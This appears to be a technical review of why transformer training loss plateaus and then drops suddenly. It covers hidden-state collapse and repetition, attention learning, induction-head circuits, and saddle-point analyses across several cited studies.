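Multiplying the correct attention weights by c = 10 also worked when it began at step 25, 50 or 75. The hidden states immediately became less similar, then repetition fell and the model converged. The size of the effect is hard to interpret because a larger c also increases the gradient to the query and key weights, so the model both uses its attention more strongly and learns it faster.

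In the runs with trained attention, the MLP still had to learn to combine the two numbers, and the model did this quickly, so modular addition can't be what takes so long. The trained embeddings don't explain the improvement either, because they didn't help without trained attention. Similarity was lower with all attention weights in place, which suggests that the value and output weights contribute to the collapse as well as the queries and keys.

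The trained MLP's failure to help is weaker evidence because the comparison is uneven. The trained attention kept the embeddings it was trained with, while the trained MLP was paired with new embeddings and new value weights, so its inputs were in a form it had not been trained on.

### Is repetition a cause or a symptom?

All the successful interventions changed attention, and the plateau, the repetition and the collapse changed with it. This supports the idea that slow attention learning is the bottleneck. It doesn't show that repetition itself affects the loss, because none of the interventions suppressed repetition without improving attention. A test would have to do that, perhaps by penalising parallel hidden states, and see whether the plateau became shorter.

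Other results in the study make it unlikely that repetition contributes independently to the plateau. In the simplest of three "repeat" tasks, every answer is a copy of the first input. A single training step raised the cosine similarity to about 0.5, and the loss had no noticeable plateau, though accuracy plateaued briefly. Gopalani and Hu conclude that repetitive sequences are easy for a transformer to learn, and that this is probably why it tends to produce them early in training.

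Repetition is the right answer in that task, so the model never has to stop repeating itself. In a second version, the first eight answers equal the first input and the other eight equal that input plus 1. Early in training, the model gave almost the same answer at all 16 positions, which is wrong for at least half of them. It had to stop repeating itself to solve this version, but the loss still had no plateau. All the answers depend on the same input, so the attention pattern is presumably much easier to learn than one that differs at every position.

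In the rearrangement task, by contrast, repetition had declined by about step 100. The model then reached a partial solution, with the right items in the wrong order, so it had stopped repeating itself but had not yet solved the task. Repetition therefore seems neither enough to cause a plateau nor necessary for one to continue.

### Why the hidden states might collapse

Gopalani and Hu leave open why the collapse occurs and why attention is slow to learn. Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, offer a possible answer to both. They study a one-layer transformer that classifies sequences and whose initial weights are all of a very small size ε. To the lowest order in ε, its output depends on the weights only through the product

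x̄ W_V W₁ W₂

where x̄ is the average of the token vectors, W_V contains the value weights, and W₁ and W₂ belong to the MLP. Three small matrices make this term of size ε³. The query and key weights are missing because they affect the output only by making attention uneven, which requires two more small factors and so gives a term of size ε⁵.

At first, the value and MLP weights grow while the queries and keys hardly change. Chen and Luo prove that, under a condition they check in experiments, the value weights also align with a single direction. If the same happened in a model that predicts many tokens, every position would receive roughly the same average, mapped onto roughly the same direction, so the hidden states would become nearly parallel. But their proof covers a classifier with softmax attention, so it only suggests an explanation for the collapse in the linear-attention model.

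Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, explain the late start of attention in another way. Their model has to decide whether a word contains a particular symbol, which it must discover from labelled words. It computes

f = Σ βᵢγᵢ − 1

where γᵢ is the share of attention on symbol i and βᵢ is the output weight for that symbol. The shares add up to 1. If all the output weights equal some number b, then f = b − 1 however the model distributes its attention, so changing the attention can't reduce the loss. Attention receives a useful training signal only once the output weights differ.

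Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that the model solves the problem when training takes one step on the output weights, then one large step on attention, and then trains the output weights further. Taking the attention step first fails for some target symbols. They saw the same pattern in a simplified in-context task where the model predicts the next symbol from pairs seen earlier in the sequence. Training the output weights first gave perfect test accuracy, while a single attention step followed by output training gave 26%. When they trained all the weights together, in the usual way, the output weights separated before attention changed.

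They suggest that this may help explain the plateaus in Gopalani and Hu. The finding that a trained MLP doesn't help is compatible with this explanation if attention needs the whole path to the output to be informative. A trained MLP alone would then not supply the missing signal, because the path also runs through the embeddings, the value weights and the final linear map. No run used trained versions of all three while leaving the queries and keys untrained.

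### Early checkpoints of language models

Gopalani and Hu then looked for the same signs in saved checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They gave each checkpoint 100 school science questions, had it generate eight tokens for each, and compared the last-layer hidden states for those tokens. The average cosine similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many outputs repeated a single token, such as a line break. Choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities gave similar results, so always choosing the most likely token did not cause the collapse.

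OLMo-2 7B, another open language model, had a similarity of about 0.93 at step 150, its first available checkpoint. The similarity fell to 0.43 by step 600.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, independently found an early collapse in both model families. They compared the last hidden states of 15,000 different texts, whereas Gopalani and Hu compared positions within one output. Their measure is the effective rank, exp(Σ pₖ ln(1/pₖ)), where pₖ is the share of the variation that lies along direction k. It is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and equals the width of the hidden state if the variation is spread evenly across all directions. The effective rank fell rapidly while the learning rate was ramping up, then rose two- to threefold.

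Li and colleagues show that after 1,000 steps, OLMo-2 7B was still producing repetitive text unrelated to the prompt. Its hidden states on the science questions were no longer nearly parallel at the step-600 checkpoint. The prompts differed, but repetition in the text may last longer than the collapse of the hidden states.

The training loss of these language models fell almost continuously, including while their hidden states were collapsing. The checkpoints show that repetition and collapse occur outside toy tasks, but they provide no evidence that either holds the loss on a plateau.

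### From one rule to a mixture

Gopalani and Hu trained every model on a single rule, so applying these findings to task mixtures requires an inference. The regression experiments of Kim and colleagues give a reason to doubt the role of repetition in particular. When the regression weights had a non-zero mean, the model gave a different answer to every query but stayed on the plateau. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, similarly found that in a simplified transformer trained on Markov chains, a term that repeats the last state vanishes quickly while the plateau continues.

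The role of attention generalizes better. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted the attention intervention to a mixture of 256 rules. Each sequence showed 16 successive states of a row of cells, with each cell in one of four colours. A hidden rule determined each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The model had to infer the rule from earlier states and attend to the right three cells to apply it.

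Longer rows made the plateau longer, and with 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues increased the attention scores for the three relevant cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps regardless of row length. They defined its end as a loss below 1.3 nats, only slightly better than the 1.386 nats from guessing among four colours, so the 100 steps cover only the time before the loss began to fall, not the time the model took to learn the task. They did not track repeated outputs, so the effect of repetition in this mixture remains untested.

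They found similar evidence for attention in Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. For several simple skills, such as continuing a pattern from earlier in the prompt, they located the checkpoint at which the model first got a test prompt right, then copied attention patterns from that checkpoint into the one before it. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. Some gain was expected because they had picked those heads for their effect on the same prompt, but its size shows that the earlier checkpoint could already do much of the remaining computation.

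In the mixture of cell rules, the intervention directed the model to the three relevant cells. This did not reveal which rule was active, because those cells are in the same relative positions under every rule. Changing the number of rules also left the length of the plateau unchanged. Most of the delay in that mixture therefore came from learning which cells to attend to, and little of it from having many rules to tell apart.

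## How can slowly growing attention circuits make the loss drop suddenly?

In Gopalani and Hu's experiments, attention moved steadily towards the right positions, while the loss stayed flat and then fell steeply. The best-studied example of this is the induction head, which has several parts that are of little use until all of them work. Gradual growth in each part can therefore produce a sudden improvement in prediction.

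### Looking up what came next last time

Consider this sequence:

fox, 3, owl, 7, fox

Each animal is paired with a number, and the pairings change from one sequence to the next. The right continuation is 3, but a transformer can't store this pairing in its weights, so it has to look it up in the context.

The lookup takes two attention layers. At each position, a head in the first layer attends to the previous position and copies its token into a separate part of the hidden state, so each position holds both its own token and the one before it.

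| Position | Own token | Copied from the position before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fox | nothing |
| 2 | 3 | fox |
| 3 | owl | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | owl |
| 5 | fox | 7 |

A head in the second layer forms its query from the last token, "fox", and its keys from the copied tokens in the right-hand column. The query matches the key at position 2, so the head reads that position's own token, 3, and adds it to the hidden state at position 5. The output map then gives 3 a high probability. Strictly, the induction head is only this second head, but many writers use the name for the whole circuit.

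Neither head is much use alone. With only the first, position 5 holds the information that 7 came just before it, which doesn't help. With only the second, the query "fox" can't match position 2, which holds just the number 3. The head could match the earlier "fox" at position 1, but copying it would predict "fox". Even if both heads work perfectly, they don't help if the output map can't yet decode their output.

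### The arithmetic of a product

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate the consequence with a toy model in which three vectors have to be learned together and only their product affects the loss. The effect is already visible with three single numbers. Let a, b and c be the strengths of three parts, with 1 meaning finished, and let the loss be

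½(1 − abc)²

Gradient descent then increases a at the rate bc(1 − abc), and b and c at the corresponding rates. If all three start at 0.1, the factor bc is 0.01, so a receives about 1% of the gradient it would if the other two parts were finished. The parts take 8.1 units of time to grow from 0.1 to 0.5, while the loss falls only from 0.499 to 0.383. They reach 0.9 just 1.4 units later, and the loss drops to 0.037.

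If b and c are 1 from the start, the rate for a becomes 1 − a. That rate is highest at the beginning, so the loss falls at once and a goes from 0.1 to 0.9 in 2.2 units. Every part grows continuously, and the plateau, which Singh and colleagues trace to a saddle point, occurs because each part grows slowly while the others are small.

### Moving the transition in language models

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) made the induction head the leading explanation of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this benefit from context was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion training tokens, rose to about 0.4 nats by 5 billion, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed during this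 rise. The researchers identified them by their behaviour on repeated random sequences. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises the probability of predicting that token next.

The overall loss showed only a small bump, since most tokens in ordinary text don't depend on copying. The loss on individual tokens changed more. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys". They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", as one would expect from a lookup, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

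Two changes that happen together may still have separate causes, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In their "smeared key" models, each head can mix the key at position j with the key before it:

new key at j = s × kⱼ + (1 − s) × kⱼ₋₁

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. At s = 0.5, the key of the first number in the example is an equal mix of the keys for "3" and "fox", so the second "fox" can attend to it without help from an earlier layer. If induction heads drive the transition, this change should make one-layer models go through it too and might make deeper models go through it sooner, and it did both.

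*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, points out that the smeared key changes whether and when the circuit forms, whereas removing a head from a finished model shows that the model needs that head at that checkpoint. Olsson and colleagues also removed heads from finished models, and small models without MLPs lost nearly all the benefit from context when they lost their induction heads.

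The smeared key does not fully isolate the effect of induction heads, because it makes the previous token available to every head and would help any mechanism that uses neighbouring pairs. Olsson and colleagues raise a similar worry that the transition may be the point at which a model first learns to combine layers, with induction heads as one result among several. For their largest models they had no ablations and only about 15 checkpoints, so the evidence for those models is mostly correlational.

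Later work on language models shows that the timing of these attention changes varies. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that in models with about a billion active parameters, the induction circuit reached its final size at 20 to 23 billion tokens on one dataset and at about 6 billion on another. Heads also came to put much of their attention on the first token of the text, but on the first dataset this change was half complete only after 264 billion tokens in one model and 419 billion in another. A "phase transition in attention" can therefore refer to changes that happen far apart in training.

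A special batch of data doesn't seem to trigger the change either. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated which training samples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training, even though the heads' scores jumped. Influential samples from before or after the jump still worked when the experimenters moved them into the jump window, and the heads kept developing even when the experimenters masked 95% of the samples in that window. These results fit well with a slow build-up of the heads.

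### A slope that leads to a cliff

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) reduced the circuit to a few parameters. The full network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier. It received eight labeled items and then a target item, and had to choose the target's label from 32 possibilities. One of the eight items always belonged to the target's class. Many training sequences used new classes with random labels, so the network couldn't rely on memorized labels.

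Accuracy on these sequences first rose slowly and then jumped to nearly 100%. During the slow phase, the network learned to predict one of the eight labels in the context, but not which one was correct. That raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8 and lowers the best possible loss from 3.47 to 2.08 nats. At the jump, tokens in the first layer began to attend to their predecessors and the target began to attend to the correct label, as an induction head requires.

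Let p be the strength with which each token attends to the one before it, and m the strength of the match in the second layer. For N pairs, Reddy's simplified model gives the share of the target's attention on the correct label as

eʸ / (eʸ + 2N), where y = m × eᵖ / (eᵖ + N)

The fraction in y is the attention that a label pays to its own item. With eight pairs, the formula gives these values:

| Previous-token strength p | Match strength m | Attention on the correct label |
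|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0 | 5.9% |
| 0 | 4 | 8.9% |
| 5 | 4 | 74% |

A strong first layer has no effect without the match, but the match helps slightly on its own, because a first layer that spreads its attention evenly still picks up a little of the right item.

The third number, r, is the strength with which the classifier turns the attended label into an answer. With L possible labels, the loss is

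ln(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (L − N)e^(−z′))

where z = r(eʸ − 1)/(eʸ + 2N) is the correct label's lead over the other labels in the context, and z′ = r·eʸ/(eʸ + 2N) is its lead over labels that are absent. At y = 0, the lead z is zero whatever the value of r, but z′ still grows with r. The network can therefore learn to rule out absent labels before either attention layer works, and this takes the loss from ln L towards ln N. When Reddy ran gradient descent on the formula, r rose slowly first. Then m and p grew quickly and the loss fell off what Reddy calls a cliff.

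The formula predicts that growing r first won't reduce the loss if every possible label appears in the context (L = N), because there are no absent labels to rule out. Reddy trained the three-number model, together with its classifier, on eight labels and eight pairs. Two of six runs found the induction solution, and the other four drifted slowly towards a worse one. The full network also learned reliably only when there were more labels than pairs. So the partial solution supplies the training signal that the attention layers need.

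### Holding parts fixed during training

Reddy inferred the parts from a simplified model. Singh and colleagues tested them in a transformer by clamping, or fixing chosen activations at their ideal values throughout training while the network learned the rest. Each sequence contained two labeled images of handwritten characters, then a third image from one of the same two classes. The data had 50 classes and five labels, with labels assigned to classes at random in each sequence.

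The loss plateaued at ln 2, or 0.693 nats, where the model gave the two labels in the context equal probability. The loss then dropped almost to zero, and the model handled new characters and new pairs of labels. As in Reddy's task, the model was already using the context during the plateau, since ignoring it would have given a loss of ln 5, or 1.609 nats.

For the clamping runs, Singh and colleagues left only one head active in the second layer.

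| Part already in place | What the loss did while the rest was learned |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| First layer's attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| Whole first layer | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 |
| Copying of the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
| First layer and copying | Almost smooth decline |
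| First layer and matching | Smooth decline |

They conclude from this that three parts interact: the first layer, the match in the second layer, and the copying of the label to the output. Most earlier work focused on the first two and treated copying as easy. Fixing the first layer's attention pattern alone barely helped, so that pattern may be a poor measure of the whole circuit's progress.

A further experiment partly answers the objection that any task gets easier when most of the solution is supplied. With the other parts clamped, raising the number of classes slowed the learning of the match but not of the copying, while raising the number of labels slowed the copying but not the match. In the unclamped network, both changes delayed the drop in loss. The two parts therefore respond to different features of the data, and a delay in either one delays the whole circuit. The exact count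 of three parts is less certain, since it depends on how Singh and colleagues divided the computation and which curves they judged smooth.

The full network had eight heads in its second layer, and several became induction heads. The strongest reached 98% accuracy alone, but removing it lowered the network's accuracy by only one percentage point because the other heads compensated. Barez and colleagues attribute the sharp transition to the combined effect of many gradually developing heads. However, the single-head runs also jumped, only later, which counts against that interpretation. Having more heads speeds up learning, but the jump is abrupt because the parts of a single circuit depend on each other.

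### From thousands of weights to three

Reddy, as well as Singh and colleagues, had to choose which parts of the model to look at. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, instead derive the parts from the symmetry of the task. Each of their sequences contains N items with labels, followed by one of the items again. Every item, label and position marker is a random vector of D numbers. The model has two attention layers and a linear output map, with 28D² weights in all, or 114,688 if D = 64.

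Muşat and colleagues prove that training moves these weights in only 19 independent directions, whatever the size of D or N. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that the distributions of item vectors, labels and position markers each stay the same when all vectors of that kind are rotated together. Such rotations then leave the average gradient unchanged too. Very few matrices stay the same under all these rotations, so each block of weights must be zero, a multiple of the identity matrix or, where positions are involved, a mix of the identity and one fixed matrix that links a label's position to its item's. The 19 multipliers describe the whole model. Weights from ordinary training, with random batches, showed the same structure.

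Only three of the 19 grew large, and they correspond to Reddy's p, m and r. To test whether the other 16 had helped during training, Muşat and colleagues trained the model again without them. The three grew in much the same way, and the loss dropped slightly earlier. In this model, then, the induction head can form without help from other parts of the network.

Muşat and colleagues then worked out the order in which the three emerge, counting each as present once it passes ½. The order is the reverse of the order in which the trained model uses them:

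1. The output map comes first, after a time proportional to N. Untrained attention returns the average of everything in the context, which contains the right label diluted by a factor of about N. Passing this average on is slightly better than predicting zero.
2. The match in the second layer comes next, after a time proportional to N². Its signal depends on the diluted label and also on the faint trace of the right item that an untrained first layer leaves at that label. The two dilutions multiply.
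3. Attention to the previous token comes last. Once the other two parts are in place, its training signal is strong and it grows quickly.

The total time is therefore proportional to N², so doubling the number of pairs should make the wait about four times as long. This result also assumes, among other things, that only the three numbers can change and that the repeated item is always the last one listed. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) found that the wait on a similar lookup task grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, which makes it 4.8 times as long for each doubling. The wait also grew with the size of the vocabulary, to the power 0.79. The theory doesn't cover the effect of vocabulary size, because its items are random vectors with no fixed vocabulary.

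### A jump in the amount of data

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Phase Transitions in Attention* that a scaling law for the waiting time doesn't settle whether the change is truly discontinuous or merely fast. They study only the first layer's job, in which a single attention layer must output the previous token at each position. They ask which attention pattern is most probable after P training sequences if the weights were random beforehand, and they do this without following gradient descent.

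Bayes' rule gives every pattern a score, the negative logarithm of its probability, which has two main terms:

score = cost of producing the pattern with random weights + misfit to the P sequences

The favored attention pattern is the one with the lowest score. The first term of the score doesn't depend on P, while the second counts for more as P grows. By symmetry, the only patterns that matter are mixtures of attending to all positions equally and attending only to the previous one. The score therefore depends on two numbers, the amounts of each in the mixture. With softmax attention, only one of them is free, because the attention weights must sum to one.

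With softmax, this landscape has two valleys, one near uniform attention and one near copying. More data deepens the copying valley. At about 300 sequences the valleys are equally deep, and beyond that point the most probable pattern switches from uniform attention to copying without passing through the mixtures in between. Physicists call this a first-order transition, like the freezing of water. In linear attention, the uniform pattern appears first, and copying replaces it continuously as P grows.

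Lavie and colleagues checked these predictions by training networks with Adam, a standard optimiser, and with a noisy method designed to sample from the Bayesian distribution. The softmax networks jumped at close to the predicted amount of data across a range of sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes. The theory predicts that this data threshold grows with sequence length ℓ roughly as ℓ(ln ℓ)² for softmax attention, and as ℓ^1.5 times the square root of the vocabulary size for linear attention. Softmax makes the change more abrupt, but by these estimates it also needs less data for long sequences.

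Unlike the product argument, this theory allows a single part to switch on suddenly, which could also make the loss drop abruptly. But it compares separate networks at the end of training as the number of training sequences varies, so it does not give the number of steps that one network spends on a plateau. Gopalani and Hu saw long plateaus with linear attention, so such plateaus don't require a first-order transition of this kind. The task also rewards copying the previous token directly, whereas in a real induction head, the first layer's copying helps only when the second layer uses it. Lavie and colleagues leave the two-layer case to future work.

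### Jumps with no earlier token to find

For lookup tasks, there is strong evidence that completing the circuit causes the drop. The loss drops when the circuit is complete, and experimenters can make this happen earlier by supplying parts of the circuit or later by making a part harder to learn. At the drop, the model gains the ability to read an answer that is already in the context. It does not choose among stored tasks, because the pairings are new in every sequence.

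In many tasks, the model can't look up the answer in the context. In the earlier example with four rules, the context shows 2 → 5 and the query is 7, which hasn't appeared before. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads in large models may also match tokens that are merely similar, and they found heads that both copy exact sequences and take part in more abstract behaviour. But matching 7 to 2 would return 5, and the right answer is 0. An induction head might do part of the computation, but the model also has to work out that the rule adds 3 and apply it to a new number.

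The same is true of regression, which fits the retrieval experiment of Kim and colleagues.

The product argument requires only that a model have several parts that are nearly useless without each other. These parts need not be attention heads, so the argument could also apply to the plateaus that Kim and colleagues saw in Mamba and Hyena. To show that it holds for a mixture of regression tasks, researchers would have to identify the parts and clamp them one at a time, as Singh and colleagues did for the induction head.

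## Is the plateau a saddle point of the loss?

In the product argument, the gradient is zero if all parts start at exactly zero, so training never leaves this point. Training that starts nearby leaves slowly. In simple models, researchers have worked out how long leaving takes, which parts grow first, and what the model computes in the meantime.

### Two small numbers

The simplest case has two weights, a and b, and the loss

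L = ½(1 − ab)²

Gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rates

da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab)

Both rates are zero at a = b = 0, where the loss is 0.5. Raising both weights to 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.490, but setting a to 0.1 and b to −0.1 raises it to 0.510. The origin is therefore a saddle point, a point where the gradient is zero and the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

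Weights that start equal stay equal, and their product s = ab then obeys

ds/dt = (a² + b²)(1 − s) = 2s(1 − s)

While s is small, it grows exponentially from a tiny value, so for a long time there is little to see. The exact solution is that ln(s/(1 − s)) rises by 2 in each unit of time, which gives these waiting times:

| Starting value of s | Time to reach 0.1 | Further time to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
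| 10⁻⁶ (a = b = 0.001) | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| 10⁻¹² (a = b = 0.000001) | 12.7 | 2.2 |

The loss is still 0.405 when s reaches 0.1, and 0.005 when s reaches 0.9. Starting closer to the saddle lengthens the plateau by 6.9 units but doesn't change the drop.

A third factor makes the wait much longer. If the loss is ½(1 − abc)², as in the induction-head example, and all three weights start at the same small size ε, each grows at a rate of about a², and the wait is about 1/ε. Growing from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 98 units of time, and growing from 0.001 to 0.5 takes 998. With two factors, starting ten times smaller adds only 2.3 units. The shape of the loss near the origin explains the difference. With two factors, the loss falls as ½ − a² along the line where the weights are equal, so it curves downwards. With three, it falls as ½ − a³, and the curvature at the origin is zero in every direction, so measuring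 it there would not reveal a direction in which the loss falls.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that similar laws hold for nonlinear feedforward networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. Suppose the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at ordinary size. The wait then grows as log(1/ε) if r is 2 and as 1/ε^(r−2) if r is 3 or more. The total number of layers affects only the constants, so a very deep network with two small layers still has a logarithmic wait.

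The proof requires the answer to correlate directly with the input, and many in-context tasks lack this correlation. In linear regression with weights that average zero, a large query value is as likely to have a negative answer as a positive one. A correlation appears only when the query is multiplied by something computed from the examples, so a theory of in-context plateaus has to include attention.

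### One drop or a staircase

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, solved such a case. Their model is a single layer of linear attention, and each sequence contains N examples of a linear function y = w·x, with new weights w, followed by a query. The attention layer computes β, the average of yx over the examples, which is also the starting point of Kwon and colleagues' model. Each head then multiplies β by the query:

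head output = v βᵀU x

Here x is the query, v is the head's value weight, and U is the matrix that merges its key and query weights. Many theoretical papers train this merged matrix directly. The output then depends on the product of v and U, much like ab in the example above. Zhang and colleagues show that the gradient is zero only if all the weights are zero or the model has reached the best solution. The loss therefore has one plateau and one drop, and the length of the plateau is proportional to the logarithm of one over the initial size of the weights.

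Transformers keep the key and query weights separate. In the simplest version, each head has one key vector k and one query vector q:

head output = v (β·k)(q·x)

This is a product of three factors, and its training loss falls in a series of plateaus and sudden drops. If the inputs have D dimensions, the gradient is zero at 2ᴰ solutions, each corresponding to a set of input directions that the model has learned to use. Training from small weights visits only D + 1 of these solutions, adding directions in order from highest input variance to lowest. Learning a direction with variance λ takes time proportional to 1/λ². At each drop, the key and query vectors of one head line up with the next direction and grow, while the other heads hardly change.

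Zhang and colleagues simulated four-dimensional inputs with variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, using 31 examples per sequence. Their formula gives the losses in the table. The middle column shows the model's approximate output when the true function is 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ + x₄, with the coordinates ordered by decreasing variance.

| Directions learned | Approximate output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
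| 1 | 2x₁ | 0.64 |
| 2 | 2x₁ − x₂ | 0.38 |
| 3 | 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ | 0.21 |
| 4 | 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ + x₄ | 0.14 |

The loss in the simulations plateaued at these values. Later plateaus lasted longer, as expected from the 1/λ² rule, under which the last direction takes 16 times as long to learn as the first. The final loss is above zero because the average of yx over 31 examples is a rough estimate of the weights.

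On each plateau, the model performs principal component regression, which fits a linear function using only the directions along which the inputs vary most. On the first plateau, it outputs zero regardless of the examples, which is the no-context predictor for this task. On every later plateau, it already estimates part of w from the context, and would do so for functions it has never seen. The loss can therefore drop when the model extends an in-context computation it already performs, not only when it first learns one.

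The number of plateaus depends on how many key-query pairs each head has. With eight-dimensional inputs and one pair per head, the loss had eight plateaus. With two pairs per head it had four conspicuous ones, and with four pairs it had two. All the pairs in a head share one value weight. The first pair learns slowly until that weight grows. For later pairs in the same head the value weight is already large, and only the key and query weights are still small. The remaining directions in Kwon and colleagues' model catch up for the same reason. An ordinary head usually has room for dozens of pairs, which may be why the regression runs of Kim and colleagues, with ten-dimensional inputs, had one plateau and not ten.

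Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with softmax attention. The merged version again had one drop in the loss, and the separate version had several, with much slower training between them. So the pattern doesn't depend on removing the softmax, although the model was still a single layer without MLPs. Not every saddle produces a series of separate drops. In Rawal and DeWeese's feedforward networks, which output one number, the network learns several features of the target together as it leaves the saddle, in proportions fixed in advance.

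### Why errors can cancel on a plateau

For tasks with discrete symbols, the best-studied case is the in-context n-gram task. Each sequence comes from a new random table that gives the probabilities of the next symbol after every combination of the previous n − 1 symbols. The model never sees the table and has to estimate the probabilities by counting. Simpler predictors, or sub-n-grams, count with less of the history. For example, take the sequence

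A B C B B C A B

and suppose that the next symbol depends on the last two, which makes n equal to 3.

| Predictor | What it counts | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | All symbols so far | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Bigram | Symbols that followed an earlier B | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Trigram | Symbols that followed an earlier A B | 0% | 0% | 100% |

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* proves that, for a simplified two-layer transformer, the sub-n-gram predictors are near-stationary points, where the gradient is almost zero. The model still makes avoidable errors at these points. However, the gradient for each weight is an average, over all possible sequences, of the prediction error times that weight's effect on the logarithm of the prediction. These products can cancel even if the errors are large.

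Suppose that in one table, C follows B 90% of the time when the symbol before B is A and 50% of the time when it is C, and that the two cases are equally common. A bigram predictor gives C a probability of 70% in both cases, which is 20 points too low in the first and 20 points too high in the second. Changing a weight that shifts both predictions equally can't reduce the average loss. To reduce it, the model has to use the symbol before B to make different predictions in the two cases.

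At the bigram solution, no small change to a single weight makes this possible. In the construction used for the proof, the first-layer head that would fetch the older symbol outputs zero, and the second layer does not use that head's output. If only one of them changes, the older symbol still has no effect on the second layer's output, so the two have to change together, as a and b do.

The gradient vanishes only for infinitely long sequences and infinitely large attention weights. In a short sequence, the counts are noisy estimates of the true probabilities, which leaves a small gradient. The size of the weights matters less, because their contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as they grow.

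A training run with five symbols and sequences of 32 tokens still went through the expected stages. At first, both first-layer heads spread their attention evenly. On the next plateau, both attended to the previous symbol and the model behaved like a bigram predictor. One head then shifted its attention to the symbol before that, and the loss dropped to the trigram level. Before this drop, the model had used both heads for the same symbol instead of leaving one idle, and the proof extends to this variant. Attention-only transformers without the simplifications showed the same stages.

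Models already do some in-context learning during these plateaus. A model on the bigram plateau has learned a bigram predictor, which does much the same thing as an induction head, but it can't yet match a longer history.

However, the theorem doesn't prove that the plateau is a saddle. The proof covers the gradient but not the curvature, and a stationary point could also be a local minimum. The model did leave the plateau in the experiments, but downward curvature, noise in the training batches or the small remaining gradient could each explain that.

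### Heads that compete before they specialise

In the staircase that Zhang and colleagues describe, one head grows at a time while the heads that have not yet grown stay near zero. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) reports that heads divide the work differently in a model much closer to standard practice, a one-block transformer with softmax attention, layer normalisation and residual connections. In its task, the next symbol depends on the previous twelve, split into three groups of four, and the most recent group matters most. The rule is the same in every sequence, so the model has no task to infer.

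By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group. To check that the output went through the same stages, Yüksel and colleagues trained other transformers on only the last four or eight symbols. The full model's predictions first approached those of the four-symbol model and then those of the eight-symbol one. At each stage, then, the model learned both which symbols to attend to and how to use them.

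Their theory covers a simpler regression problem and shows that heads that start almost identical move together towards the most important group. The small initial difference between the heads determines how long this period lasts. If they start within ε of each other, they stay close for a time at least proportional to log(1/ε). When one head begins to leave, the others adjust their value weights to cancel the errors it causes. The same adjustment appeared in a stripped-down transformer.

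Two experiments with this stripped-down version support the theory. When all the heads started with the same attention weights, the model learned the first group and never progressed, because nothing distinguished one head from another. When the three groups were equally important, the model learned one first and then the other two together, so there were two stages instead of three. Distinct stages thus require some parts of the problem to matter more than others, or at least some chance difference between the heads.

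### A saddle after the easy part

The saddle in the two-weight example is at the origin, but the plateaus that Kim and colleagues studied can't be there. Their models had already learned the no-context predictor, so many of the weights must have been far from zero. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a more suitable kind of saddle in *Focus and Dilution*. They train a one-layer, one-head transformer on sequences in which each symbol either repeats the previous one or comes from a fixed distribution with one very common symbol. All the sequences again follow a single rule.

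They find each point where the gradient vanishes and approximate the equations of training near it with linear ones. In this approximation, small deviations from the point grow exponentially along directions where the loss curves downwards, and the fastest-growing direction soon dominates. A deviation of size ε takes time proportional to log(1/ε) to become large, after which the weights move towards the next point where the gradient vanishes.

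At the origin, the embeddings and the output map grow first and the queries and keys hardly move, as in the earlier analysis by Chen and Luo. Training then approaches a second point, where the model assigns each symbol a probability equal to its overall frequency, regardless of the input. Chen and colleagues prove that this point is a saddle. Changes to the embeddings and the output map shrink or stay the same, but the query and key weights can grow along one direction, each in proportion to the other. This is the same as the two-weight example, except that the rest of the network is already in place.

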